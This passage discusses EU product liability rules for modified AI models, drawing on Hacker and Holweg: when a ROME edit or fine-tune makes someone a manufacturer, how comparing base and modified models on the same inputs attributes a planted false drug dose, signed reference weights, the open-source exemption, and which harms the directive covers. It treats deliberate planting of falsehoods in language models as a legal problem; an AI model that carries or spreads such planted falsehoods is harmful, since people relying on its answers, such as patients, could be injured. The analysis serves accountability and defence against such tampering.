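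Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market can count as a manufacturer under these rules. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same as in the AI Act, so that anyone who becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer. The disagreement over compute thresholds would then also affect who counts as a manufacturer. A ROME edit would normally be too small to meet the Commission's one-third criterion. Hacker and Holweg's proposal also considers new risks, so planting a false drug dose could make the editor a manufacturer.

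A modifier who does qualify is responsible only for defects in the part they changed. Someone who fine-tuned a model that already contained a falsehood could therefore argue that someone earlier was responsible for it. To settle such disputes, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base model and testing it and the modified model on the same inputs. If the base model gives the right dose and the modified one doesn't, the fault probably came from the modification. The test needs an authentic base model, so signed reference weights would be useful evidence in court as well as protecting users. They also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which could show who had altered a model.

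The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would usually not cover an unpaid hobbyist who shares a model. A business that builds such a model into a product it sells can still be liable for the product, which gives it a reason to check signatures, ask suppliers for provenance and test the answers that could hurt someone. Where signed originals exist, checking them takes very little effort, so a company that didn't check would also find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

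Many planted falsehoods would still not lead to a claim under the revised directive, which covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss or corruption of their data. A patient injured by a false dose could bring a claim, but a user told by a history chatbot that Gagarin was the first man on the moon could not. Hacker and Holweg note that the directive also leaves out discrimination and violations of personality rights, such as a false accusation against a real person. Victims would have to rely on national law, as the Commission has withdrawn a proposed EU directive on AI liability that might have helped them.
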